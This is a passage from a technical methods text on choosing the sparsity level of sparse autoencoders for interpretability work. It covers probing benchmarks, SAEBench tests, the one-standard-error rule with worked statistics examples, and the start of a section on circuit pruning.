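A weak baseline can make an SAE classifier look more useful than it is. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE classifier each latent's highest value across the whole text. It won on 19.6% of tasks against a baseline that used only the last token, but on only 8.7% when the baseline could also combine information from all the tokens.

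### Sparse probing

The first step in sparse probing is to find the latents most closely related to the labelled concept. For each latent $i$, the user compares its average strength on the $n_1$ training examples that have the concept with its average on the $n_0$ that do not:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{with}} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{without}} f_i\right|$$

A latent that averages 3.0 on spam and 0.2 on other messages has a difference of 2.8. The user keeps the latents with the largest differences, often between 1 and 16, and fits a small logistic regression classifier, called a probe, to their strengths. Kantamneni and colleagues score probes by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

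They tried the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and found that those with higher L0s gave better probes, while dictionary width hardly mattered. For most later experiments, they used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths.

Other researchers found that performance eventually falls as L0 rises. Gao and colleagues scored SAEs on GPT-2 Small by the single best latent for each of 61 tasks. Scores improved as L0 rose but were worse at 512, which is two-thirds of the model's 768 dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues found that moderate L0s sometimes did best, although the highest one-latent scores came from wide ReLU SAEs with L0s above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's peak near 200 on Gemma 2 2B fits this pattern. These results are compatible if most Gemma Scope SAEs have L0s below the peak.

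At a low L0, an SAE may leave out a weak concept or mix it with others, so no small set of latents detects it well. When L0 is near the number of dimensions, many latents are active on a large share of tokens, and the SAE no longer has to isolate concepts.

Probing also overrates dense SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested probing on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. As L0 rose, the latents' directions stayed close to the true features, but for most SAE designs the latents fired less accurately above a certain L0. Probe accuracy followed the accuracy of the directions more closely than that of the firing. When the probe used 16 latents to predict a single feature, its accuracy had a rank correlation of +0.49 with the accuracy of the directions and −0.22 with the accuracy of the firing.

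A probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so it can ignore weak false alarms. Someone who plans to treat any activity in a latent as a detection has no such threshold, so they should score the latent's firing directly, for example by F1, and may find that a lower L0 works better.

### The eight SAEBench tests

Karvonen and colleagues report these trends across the eight tests:

| Test | What a good score means | L0 it favours |
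|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well when it runs on the reconstruction | Dense |
| Absorption | A general latent still fires on specific cases | Dense |
| RAVEL | An edit changes one fact about a city or person and leaves other facts alone | Dense, above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switching off one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier | Dense, above 400 |
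| Sparse probing | A few latents detect a concept | Middling, though ReLU did best above 200 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switching off a few latents removes a misleading association from a classifier | Middling |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a latent and predict when it fires | Sparse |
| Unlearning | Suppressing some latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but not other knowledge | No clear trend with L0 |

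Extra active latents improve reconstruction, which raises loss recovered, and reduce the pressure towards absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that sparser SAEs do worse on TPP and RAVEL because of a form of feature mixing, since changing a mixed latent changes several concepts at once. That does not explain why SCR, which is closely related to TPP, favours a lower L0.

Sparse SAEs are generally easier to interpret, partly because a latent that fires rarely tends to have a simpler pattern. Gao and colleagues explained latents with short sequences of tokens and found that the explanations got worse as L0 rose. The trend reversed for a very dense SAE with 512 of its 2,048 latents active, because a latent that fires almost everywhere is trivial to explain. McDougall and colleagues saw no significant effect of L0 in Gemma Scope 2, perhaps because its L0s span a narrower range.

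Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise across the tests. This is a reasonable default for someone with several uses in mind, but two of the tests behind it, TPP and SCR, have serious faults. Chanin found that when TPP was run with 50 or more latents switched off, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. With the standard 10 latents, TPP scores had almost no correlation with how well SAEs on synthetic data had learned the true features, and a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends using neither test, which leaves RAVEL as the main evidence for an L0 above 400.

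RAVEL is more repeatable, but it does not work on every model. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs at every L0 scored about 0.50 on Qwen2.5 3B. RAVEL averages one score for changing the intended fact and another for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would also average about 0.50, with roughly 0 on the first score and 1 on the second. These results therefore give no reason to prefer one L0 over another.

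### Interpretability scores and steering

An interpretability score is a convenient way to choose an SAE because it needs no labels from the user. Wang and colleagues tested whether this score predicts how useful an SAE is for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with 16 thousand latents each, using five designs and six L0s on each of three models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B. The L0s were about 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820.

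To score interpretability, a language model described each latent from passages that activated it, then predicted which of 14 new passages would activate the latent. Ten were random, and the other four came from places where the latent activated.

This design probably favours sparse SAEs. At an L0 of 50, an average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens. If it fired independently on each token, it would fire in about 6% of random 21-token passages, so guessing "no" for the random passages would nearly always be right. At an L0 of 820, the average latent would fire in about 66% of them. Real latents fire in clusters and at very different rates, so these figures only illustrate why the task gets harder as L0 rises.

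To score steering, Wang and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activations while the model answered ten instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. They tried six steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

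They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Over all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, tau was 0.298. The more interpretable SAE of a pair was therefore also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Agreement was much stronger among sparse SAEs:

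| L0 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first row's value differs clearly from zero. The table also compares SAEs that have the same L0, so it cannot show whether interpretability is a good way to choose an L0. A better guide is the comparison within each design, across six L0s and three models. Tau was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four designs and −0.20 for the fifth, Gated SAEs, though these figures mix differences between L0s with differences between models.

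The association nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues steered only with latents that, when amplified, greatly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Tau fell to 0.08, which is not clearly different from zero. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and at least doubled on the other two models. Some of this gain may be luck, because Wang and colleagues kept the best-scoring group of latents for each SAE.

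Someone who wants to steer a model should therefore choose L0 by steering scores rather than by an interpretability score. It is better to compare the steering scores after picking promising latents in each SAE, because removing the weak latents can change the ranking of SAEs. If people will read the latents, interpretability should also count in the selection, though a score from those readers would be better than one from a language model.

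### Limits instead of averages

Many users care about two things at once, such as interpretability and reconstruction. Constrained selection extends the accuracy floor to such cases. Among the SAEs that meet the floor, it takes the one with the highest score $s(L)$ on the other measure:

$$L^\star = \arg\max_L\; s(L) \quad\text{subject to}\quad u(L) \le \varepsilon$$

*Beyond the Hard Budget* chooses its penalty weight using monosemanticity, a score that is higher when the images that activate a latent resemble each other. On validation data, the researchers chose the weight that raised this score most while keeping reconstruction on par with an SAE trained without the penalty. For one image model with $k$ at 32, monosemanticity on the test set rose from 0.189 to 0.290, while explained variance fell from 0.659 to 0.658.

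The same rule can choose $k$. These are the paper's results for ordinary TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of the ImageNet photographs, with three possible averages added:

| $k$ | Explained variance | Monosemanticity | Plain average | Average with monosemanticity counted twice | Average after rescaling both to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.775 | 0.498 | 0.637 | **0.590** | 0.50 |
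| 64 | 0.824 | 0.464 | 0.644 | 0.584 | **0.52** |
| 128 | 0.873 | 0.424 | **0.649** | 0.574 | 0.50 |

Each average selects a different $k$. Rescaling also makes the result depend on which SAEs are in the sweep, because the lowest and highest values set the scale. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine their eight tests into a single score because the weights would be arbitrary and the tests differ in scale and noise.

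If the user instead requires an explained variance of at least 0.80, the answer is 64. Raising the minimum to 0.85 changes the answer to 128, but a user can often justify a particular minimum in terms of the task. In SAEBench's unlearning test, Karvonen and colleagues tried 16 ways of suppressing latents in each SAE. They discarded any that brought the model's accuracy on unrelated questions below 99%, then kept the one that most reduced the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. This minimum is easier to defend than a weight because it is based on how much harm to unrelated knowledge they would accept.

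A limit can also be based on a check from an earlier stage. For example, a user could exclude every L0 at which decoder similarity has started to rise sharply, then choose the remaining L0 with the best task score.

### Signs of an unreliable choice

A large drop between the selection score and the test score suggests that luck decided which SAE won. Chanin repeated SAEBench's one-latent probing test on one SAE with different random seeds and found that the scores had a standard deviation of 0.009. If the scores of seven equally good SAEs varied this much by chance, the highest would be about 0.012 too high on average. Reporting that score as the final result would overstate the SAE's quality, so L0 must be chosen without using the test set.

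Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they introduced a small leak of this kind by using test scores to decide which SAEs to study further. They limited its effect by relying on a trend across many datasets and keeping three widths instead of picking the best one. The leak would have favoured the SAE probes, which still did worse than the baselines.

If nearly every L0 gives a perfect score, the task is too easy to help choose between them. On a task that asked whether a text contained "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues got an AUC of 0.999 from one latent and 1.000 from logistic regression on the raw activations. In Chanin's synthetic tests, probes with 16 latents were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, although the SAEs differed widely in how well they had learned the features. Using fewer latents or harder concepts can reveal such differences. Perfect scores can also come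 from too little data. When Kantamneni and colleagues had very few training examples, most methods tied at a perfect selection score, and the tie-breaking rule often determined which method was selected.

High accuracy can also come from something other than the concept. Karvonen and colleagues got 94% accuracy by probing the raw activations of Pythia 1B, but they got 84% from a copy of the model with random weights, so much of the performance didn't depend on anything the model had learned. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUC of 0.82 that fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Choosing L0 on that dataset would partly favor SAEs that detect full stops.

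Selection data may also differ from the data the SAE is later used on. The best "living room" latent had an AUC of 0.64 on texts translated into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. If the SAE will be used on several languages, the selection set should include all of them.

Another warning sign is a best L0 that changes with the number of latents probed. In Chanin's tests of four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the rankings from one-latent and ten-latent probes had a correlation of −0.4. Those SAEs differed in their number of nested parts, not in L0, but neighbouring L0s could be just as hard to rank. The user should probe as many latents as the application will read, then repeat the test with slightly more and slightly fewer. If the best L0 changes a lot, the evidence supports a range rather than a single value.

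The best L0 may also differ between widths and layers. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption and SCR scores got worse for most designs as dictionaries grew wider. Gemma Scope's unlearning scores were near zero at the latest layer they tested in each model, whatever the width, so a sweep there would show little difference between L0 values. A new width or layer therefore needs at least a short sweep of its own.

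### Concepts that nobody has labelled

One purpose of SAEs is to find concepts that researchers did not think to look for, but a labelled task can only test for known ones. Gao and colleagues warn that probing relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Karvonen and colleagues say that their labelled tests cover a small subset of a model's concepts and examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. Where labels exist, an ordinary classifier often detects the concept better than an SAE does, so choosing L0 by probing could tune the SAE for a task that doesn't require one.

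*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a forum post on the same experiments as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, replies that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it is unclear whether researchers are getting better at understanding models. Tests on known concepts can provide some evidence of progress because SAE training does not use the concepts' labels. If an SAE fails to isolate concepts that researchers can check, they have less reason to trust its other latents.

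The user can strengthen this check by holding out whole concepts as well as examples. With 113 tasks, for instance, the user could choose L0 on 80 and test it on the other 33. Good results on those 33 would suggest that the chosen L0 also works for concepts that weren't used to choose it.

The held-out concepts may still be more common than the unknown ones. In the toy models, too high an L0 damaged rare features most, so tests built on common concepts could lead the user to choose an L0 that is too high for rare ones. The selection set should therefore include some rare concepts.

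The downstream task can also be discovery, such as finding errors in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the activations of a latent for ungrammatical text did not match many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression on the raw activations also revealed the problem, so the SAE was not essential. To compare sparsity levels, a user could plant similar errors in a dataset and count how many an analyst finds with SAEs at each L0, and with the baseline.

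## The one-standard-error rule

The best score in a sweep often beats its neighbours by less than the measurement noise. In the invented sweep, the SAE with an L0 of 160 has a probe F1 of 0.828, only 0.008 higher than the SAE at 80. In near-ties like this, the one-standard-error rule is to choose the simplest model whose estimated score is within one standard error of the best.

### Origin and procedure

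Breiman, Friedman, Stone and Olshen introduced the rule in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984) to decide how large a tree should be. A regression tree predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, and a large tree can fit noise in its training data. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), the rule made their trees more stable and helped them find the simplest tree that predicted about as well as the best one.

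Statisticians also use the rule with the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, a penalty early SAEs also used. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and its weight $\lambda$ controls how many variables stay in the model. *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (Wu and Wang, 2019) describes how to choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. The analyst splits the data into $K$ parts, usually 5 or 10, and averages the errors on the held-out parts to get $CV(\lambda)$.

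The simplest choice is the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error, $\lambda_{min}$. The one-standard-error rule instead takes the largest penalty whose error is at most one standard error higher:

$$\hat\lambda = \max\{\lambda : CV(\lambda) \le CV(\lambda_{min}) + SE(\lambda_{min})\}$$

Suppose the best model uses 20 variables and has errors of 9, 11, 10, 12 and 8 on five parts of the data. Its average error is 10 and its standard error is 0.71, so the rule accepts any model with an average error up to 10.71. If a model with 12 variables has an average error of 10.5 and one with 6 has 11.2, the rule selects the model with 12.

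When models differ in more than one setting, the analyst must also define "simplest". Among the candidates that meet the limit, *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026) selects those with the most smoothing, then takes the one with the fewest approximating functions. A sweep over both L0 and dictionary width would need a similar rule for which setting takes priority, because the SAE with the fewest active latents may have the largest dictionary.

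### Standard error and standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the errors vary from one part of the data to another. The standard error estimates how much their average would vary if the analyst repeated the whole procedure on new data:

$$SE = \frac{SD}{\sqrt{K}}$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 1.58, so the standard error is $1.58/\sqrt5 \approx 0.71$. Using the standard deviation by mistake would raise the limit to 11.58 and select the model with 6 variables.

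Standard deviation and standard error are easy to confuse because a standard error is the standard deviation of an average. *lassopack* (2019), a guide to lasso software for the statistics program Stata, shows output with a column headed "st. dev." but selects models by one standard error. If that column already contains the standard error, a user who divided it by $\sqrt{10}$ to account for ten parts would make the margin less than a third of its proper size. *The L-test* (Paulson, Sengupta and Janson, 2025) describes the rule as allowing one standard deviation above the minimum, which would be a much wider margin if "standard deviation" here means the spread between parts.

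The formula also assumes that the $K$ errors are independent, but the models that produce them train on overlapping data. With ten parts, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their observations. Chen and Yang (2021), in *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection*, proved that the formula becomes accurate with enough data if the fitted model approaches the truth quickly, as a simple model often does. In their simulations with ten parts, the formula's standard error ranged from about a third of the true value to one and a half times it, judged by how much the cross-validation error varied over 100 datasets.

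### What the rule selects

In regression, the rule often helps identify the right variables but makes predictions slightly worse. In *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap*, Patrick and Mueller (2019) used data on 442 diabetes patients to simulate outcomes that depended on 15 of 64 variables. Minimising cross-validation error selected between 20 and 24 variables. The one-standard-error rule selected about half as many, and its penalties were in or near the range that best separated true variables from false ones. The lasso could not recover the true set exactly at any penalty.

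Patrick and Mueller also found that the rule chose about the same penalty as a resampling method that trained on only 23% of the data. This gives some sense of how strongly the rule favours small models. However, the simulation may have suited the lasso because the 15 "true" variables came from a lasso fit to the original data.

Chen and Yang tested a wider range of conditions. In one set of simulations with 1,000 observations, the rule found the exact set of true variables 85 percentage points more often than the plain minimum, among runs where the two chose different models. When every pair of variables was equally correlated, the choice made practically no difference. The plain minimum did better in some cases with few or no irrelevant variables.

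In Chen and Yang's simulations, choosing the model with the lowest cross-validation error usually gave better predictions than the one-standard-error rule. Its advantage was small on real data, where it had the lower error in 52–57% of random splits of a Boston house-price dataset and 56–59% of splits of a gene-expression dataset. A researcher who wants a short list of variables might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy and use the one-standard-error rule.

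The rule can also remove almost every variable. In *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso*, Bolouri (2026) simulated several sites that each fit a lasso to their own data and then average their coefficients. A variable selected at only one site can keep a tiny coefficient after averaging, so Bolouri shrank the averaged coefficients and set the smallest to zero. He chose the amount of shrinkage either by the lowest validation error or by the one-standard-error rule.

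In the main simulation, 30 of 600 variables mattered. The one-standard-error rule raised the F1 for finding them from 0.268 to 0.496, while prediction error rose by 6%. When Bolouri cut the signal-to-noise ratio to a quarter, the rule selected a model with no variables in 98% of runs, and F1 was 0.264 lower than with the plain minimum. When the signal is this weak, an empty model can predict almost as well as the best one.

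Paulson and colleagues preferred the plain minimum when using the lasso within a test of whether a group of variables has any effect, because the test detected real effects more often with it in every setting they tried. The evidence from regression therefore supports the one-standard-error rule mainly when the goal is to recover a sparse set of variables and the signal is strong enough to find them.

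### Why it fails on reconstruction error

No published study appears to use the one-standard-error rule to choose an SAE's L0. *Beyond the Hard Budget* trains three seeds for each configuration, which provides some of what the rule requires, but its limit on reconstruction error allows no margin for noise.

Applying the rule to reconstruction error would nearly always select the densest SAE, because held-out reconstruction usually keeps improving as L0 rises. The minimum error is therefore at the dense end of the sweep. In the regression examples, the minimum is inside the sweep because adding too many variables eventually makes held-out predictions worse.

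The margin is also tiny, because text is plentiful. Suppose the error varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1, in units of unexplained variance. Over a million tokens, the standard error is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.0001$$

In the invented sweep, the SAE at 640 leaves 0.09 unexplained and the one at 320 leaves 0.12. The gap is 300 times the standard error, so the rule selects 640. The rule would select 320 only if the researcher tested on 11 tokens or fewer.

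Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so the true standard error is larger. If the million tokens came from 1,000 texts of equal length, and errors within a text had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would be about 0.0007, which is still far too small to change the choice.

Counting variation between seeds might not change the selection either. Chaudhry and colleagues' adaptive elastic net SAEs varied unusually widely between seeds, with a standard error of about 0.02 at an L0 of about 32. Even with a margin that large, the rule would still select 640 in the invented sweep. The rule needs a score that stops improving before the dense end, such as performance on a downstream task.

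### Applying it to probe scores

The probe scores in the invented sweep peak at an L0 of 160. Since a higher F1 is better, the rule subtracts the standard error from the best score:

$$L^\star = \min\{L : s(L) \ge s(L_{best}) - SE(L_{best})\}$$

Here $s(L)$ is the average score at an L0 of $L$. If the scores at 160 have a standard deviation of 0.022 over five seeds, the standard error is about 0.010. A score qualifies under the rule if it is at least 0.818. The SAE at 80 qualifies with 0.820, but the one at 40 scores 0.808, so the rule gives an L0 of 80. Using the standard deviation instead would lower the threshold to 0.806 and give an L0 of 40.

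With twenty seeds and the same standard deviation, the standard error is about 0.005 and the lowest acceptable score is 0.823, so the rule gives 160. The extra seeds have made the measurement precise enough to separate 80 from 160, although the average scores and the SAEs' quality haven't changed. In this example, the rule gives 80 with two to seven seeds and 160 with eight or more.

Running fewer seeds therefore tends to produce a sparser choice, so a researcher who wants a sparse SAE has an incentive to run fewer. Fixing the number of seeds before seeing the scores removes that incentive, though the choice would still depend on that number.

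A small number of seeds also makes the standard error itself unreliable. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from five seeds will fall between 0.35 and 1.67 times its true value 95% of the time. If the true standard error is 0.010, that range runs from about 0.003 to 0.016, and the rule would select 160 at the low end and 80 at the high end.

The rule does not always strongly favor sparser models, because the best of several noisy scores is usually higher than that model's true score. If all seven SAEs in a sweep were equally good, and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors of the same known size, the sparsest would score within one standard error of the best only about 41% of the time.

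### Tokens, seeds and tasks

The right standard error depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to:

| What varies | What the standard error describes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or labelled examples | How one trained SAE would score on more data of the same kind | Choosing among downloaded SAEs |
| Training seeds | How other SAEs trained at the same L0 would score | Choosing an L0 for future training |
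| Tasks | How the SAE would score on other concepts | Choosing an SAE for general use |

Testing one SAE on a million tokens can give a very precise estimate of its performance, but no information about how an SAE trained with a different seed would perform. Most users of published SAEs have only one SAE at each L0, so they can choose between those SAEs but cannot tell whether the same L0 would be best if the SAEs were retrained with different seeds.

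Repeating a test on the same SAE also helps only a little. If test noise contributed as much to the invented standard deviation of 0.022 as Chanin measured for one-latent probing (0.009), averaging many repeats for each of the five SAEs would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.020. The remaining variation would come from differences between the SAEs, and only training more SAEs would reduce its effect on the average.

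Five SAEs tested on 113 concepts produce 565 scores, but researchers should not count them as 565 independent samples, because scores from the same SAE are related, and so are scores for the same concept. To estimate variation between seeds, researchers can average the 113 scores for each SAE and calculate the standard error from the five averages. To estimate variation between concepts, they can average the five scores for each concept and calculate the standard error from the 113 averages.

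If F1 varies between the 113 concepts with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the mean is about 0.009. But much of that variation may exist because some concepts are hard to detect at every L0, so the standard error is a poor guide to whether an L0 of 80 is worse than an L0 of 160.

### Comparing scores in pairs

A paired comparison removes variation that affects both SAEs equally. For each seed or concept $i$, the researcher subtracts the score at the sparser L0 from the score at the best one:

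$$d_i = s_i(L_{best}) - s_i(L)$$

The rule then accepts the sparser SAE only if the average difference is no larger than its standard error. Suppose the average difference between 160 and 80 is 0.008, with a standard error of 0.003. That is 2.7 standard errors, so the paired rule rejects 80, although the ordinary rule with five seeds would have accepted it.

How much pairing helps depends on the correlation $r$ between the paired scores. If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation and there are $n$ pairs, the standard error of the average difference is

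$$SE(\bar d) = SD\,\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.022 and five pairs of uncorrelated scores, the standard error of the difference is 0.014. Reducing it to 0.003 would require a correlation of about 0.95 between the paired scores. That is plausible if the seed mainly determines which labelled examples the probe trains on and the researcher uses the same examples at both L0s. It is less plausible if the seed mainly changes the SAEs' initial weights, since two SAEs with different L0s may develop differently from the same start.

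Ignoring this correlation can make the ordinary rule choose models that are too simple. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from nuclear physics, where researchers must decide how many resonances, or peaks, a set of measurements contains. The candidate models' errors are correlated because the models share the same data. The ordinary rule significantly underestimated the number of resonances, while a modified rule that accounted for the correlation came very close to the true number. The researchers chose the modified rule's threshold because it gave nearly unbiased results, so the rule's accuracy is partly due to tuning.

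### Indistinguishable and equivalent

Two SAEs can be indistinguishable because they perform equally well or because the test is too noisy to detect a difference. The one-standard-error rule treats both cases the same. To show that two SAEs are equivalent, a researcher has to set the largest acceptable drop in performance and then show that the true drop is probably smaller.

Suppose a user would accept a loss of up to 0.02 in F1. The two versions of the comparison between 80 and 160, each with five seeds, give these results:

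| Comparison | Average loss at 80 | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.008 | 0.014 | −0.024 to 0.040 |
| Paired | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.000 to 0.016 |

In the unpaired comparison, the loss is smaller than its standard error, so the two SAEs are indistinguishable under the rule. But the true loss could be as large as 0.040, twice what the user would accept. In the paired comparison, the loss exceeds its standard error, but the true loss is unlikely to be above 0.016. The paired data therefore give the user better grounds for choosing 80, even though the rule rejects 80 when applied to them.

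Setting an acceptable loss also reverses the effect of replication. A researcher with little data can use the one-standard-error rule to justify a sparser SAE, but an equivalence test would give them an interval too wide to show that the sparser SAE is good enough. The researcher still has to justify the acceptable loss, as with an accuracy floor, but can do so in terms of the task.

### Which way to lean

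The rule favours simple models partly because complex ones are more likely to fit noise. Among SAEs of the same width, a lower L0 gives an analyst fewer active latents to read for each token, but the number of weights stays nearly the same, so this reason does not apply well to them.

Favoring sparsity also looks unwise if setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high, as it did in the synthetic tests in *Position*. When the scores are too close to separate two L0s, it makes sense to prefer the one that would do less harm if it were wrong.

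*Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) uses this reasoning to choose between two methods for estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people. The "honest" method forms groups of people with one part of the data and estimates the effect within each group with another, which reduces overfitting. The "adaptive" method uses all the data for both steps. Hou and Fernández-Loría choose the honest method unless the adaptive method's error is at least one standard error lower in a paired comparison. They expect the honest method to do better when the signal is weak, which is also when the comparison is least reliable.

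They tested this on 7,004 datasets and measured how much accuracy each strategy lost by not always choosing the better method. The average loss was 0.0124 with their rule, 0.0136 when always using the adaptive method and 0.0344 when always using the honest method. Their rule chose the worse method 31% of the time, compared with 25% for always using the adaptive method, but its mistakes lost less accuracy. They call the margin of one standard error a convention, and found that other margins worked about as well.

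For SAEs, the same reasoning leads to a mirror rule, which takes the densest SAE within one standard error of the best:

$$L^\star = \max\{L : s(L) \ge s(L_{best}) - SE(L_{best})\}$$

In the invented sweep, this gives an L0 of 320 with either five or twenty seeds, because the score at 320 is only 0.002 below the best. The mirror rule has the opposite problem with replication, because noisier data can make its choice denser but never sparser.

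Favoring a larger model may bring little benefit. *A Double Machine Learning Approach to Estimate the Effects of Musical Practice* (2018) compares students who play music with students who do other activities, adjusting for other differences between them. Including more variables can reduce the bias from omitting an important difference, but adding variables beyond the baseline model made the two groups only marginally more comparable and slightly reduced the precision of the estimates.

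The mirror rule is also a poor fit for probe scores, which already tend to be too high for dense SAEs. Choosing the densest SAE in a near-tie would add to that bias. The ordinary rule, which favours sparser SAEs, is easier to defend when the user will treat any activity in a latent as a detection.

A reasonable compromise is to use decoder similarity to rule out L0s that are clearly too low, then apply the ordinary rule to the rest. In the invented sweep, this excludes L0s of 80 and below, and the ordinary rule then selects 160 with either five or twenty seeds.

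## Deciding how far to prune a circuit

Pruning a circuit has much the same trade-off as choosing an L0, because a smaller circuit usually reproduces the model less accurately. But a researcher can prune one trained model to many sizes, whereas each L0 normally requires a new SAE. The noise therefore comes mainly from the prompt sample and the pruning method's settings, and less from training seeds.

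### How pruning works

The researcher chooses a behaviour, collects prompts that produce it, and decides what counts as a node in the graph. Nodes can be large components, such as attention heads, or small ones, such as single neurons or latents. The researcher then looks for the parts that matter. Some methods rank the parts by their estimated effect on the behaviour and remove the weakest first. Others give each part an on/off switch, called a mask, and train the masks to preserve the behaviour with as few parts as possible.

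"Removing" a part means replacing its activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average activation, or its activation on a matched prompt with a different correct answer.

Researchers then test whether the circuit is sufficient by removing everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. They test whether it is necessary by removing only the circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

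Gao, Rajaram and colleagues give an unusually readable example of a pruned circuit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

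The size of a circuit can be set in several places:

| Setting | How it determines size |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Remove each part whose removal changes the output by less than a fixed amount |
| Penalty weight | Train masks to minimize task loss plus a price for each part kept |
| Target loss | Keep the fewest parts that achieve a given task loss |
| Fixed count | Keep a chosen number of parts, usually those with the highest scores |

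Methods often combine a sparsity penalty with a target loss. Gao and colleagues train masks with a penalty on the number of nodes, but the number left after training can be far from what the task needs, so they then search for the number that exactly reaches a target loss. The penalty weight affects which nodes the method tends to keep, and the target loss determines how many. They tune the weight and seven other settings with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

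### Rules that test only what remains

Gao and colleagues use a target loss of 0.15 unless they state otherwise. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token, since $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$. But the loss is an average, so a circuit could reach the target by giving the correct token a probability of 99% on 95% of prompts and only 6% on the rest. Before measuring the loss, they rescale and shift the pruned model's outputs to improve calibration, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

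Their main comparison used a weight-sparse model and an ordinary model with similar overall performance, each pruned to many target losses. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given loss, so the result does not depend on choosing 0.15 as the target.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, set limits on two measures and left the final choice to a person. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then sees the beginning of that sequence again and has to predict what came next. They pruned five Pythia models with ACDC, an algorithm that removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold $\tau$. ACDC measures this change as KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit assigns the same probability as the full model to each possible next token.

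The threshold $\tau$ applies to each edge separately, so it does not limit the total divergence. For Pythia 410M, a $\tau$ of 0.00025 removed about 77,000 of 80,581 edges and left a circuit with a divergence of 0.285, more than a thousand times $\tau$. The paper's formula compares the circuit's total divergence with $\tau$, but the algorithm cannot have done this. A reimplementation should compare $\tau$ with the change in divergence caused by removing each edge.

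Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds per model and kept those on the frontier of size and divergence. They then discarded circuits that retained less than 80% of the full model's accuracy, had a divergence of 0.5 or more, or fell outside an expected size range. A reviewer chose one of the remaining thresholds for each model.

For Pythia 1.4B, the divergence limit restricted pruning much more than the accuracy limit did. On 225 validation examples, the accuracy limit allowed 44 more errors than the full model made. The chosen circuit made 13 more than the full model, but its divergence was 0.499, just inside the limit. It kept 2,097 edges, while the next thresholds on either side gave circuits with 3,770 and 1,197. The reviewer's choice of threshold therefore changed the circuit's size considerably. It had less effect on how well the circuits worked across common and rare words.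 Moving one threshold up or down changed that measure by at most 5.5 percentage points in any of the five models.

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) used a simpler rule to compare ordinary pruning with a method that trains the model to make its circuits smaller. The rule selects the smallest circuit whose accuracy on 2,000 validation examples is within 0.05 of the full graph's. Another 1,000 test examples were held out until after the selection.

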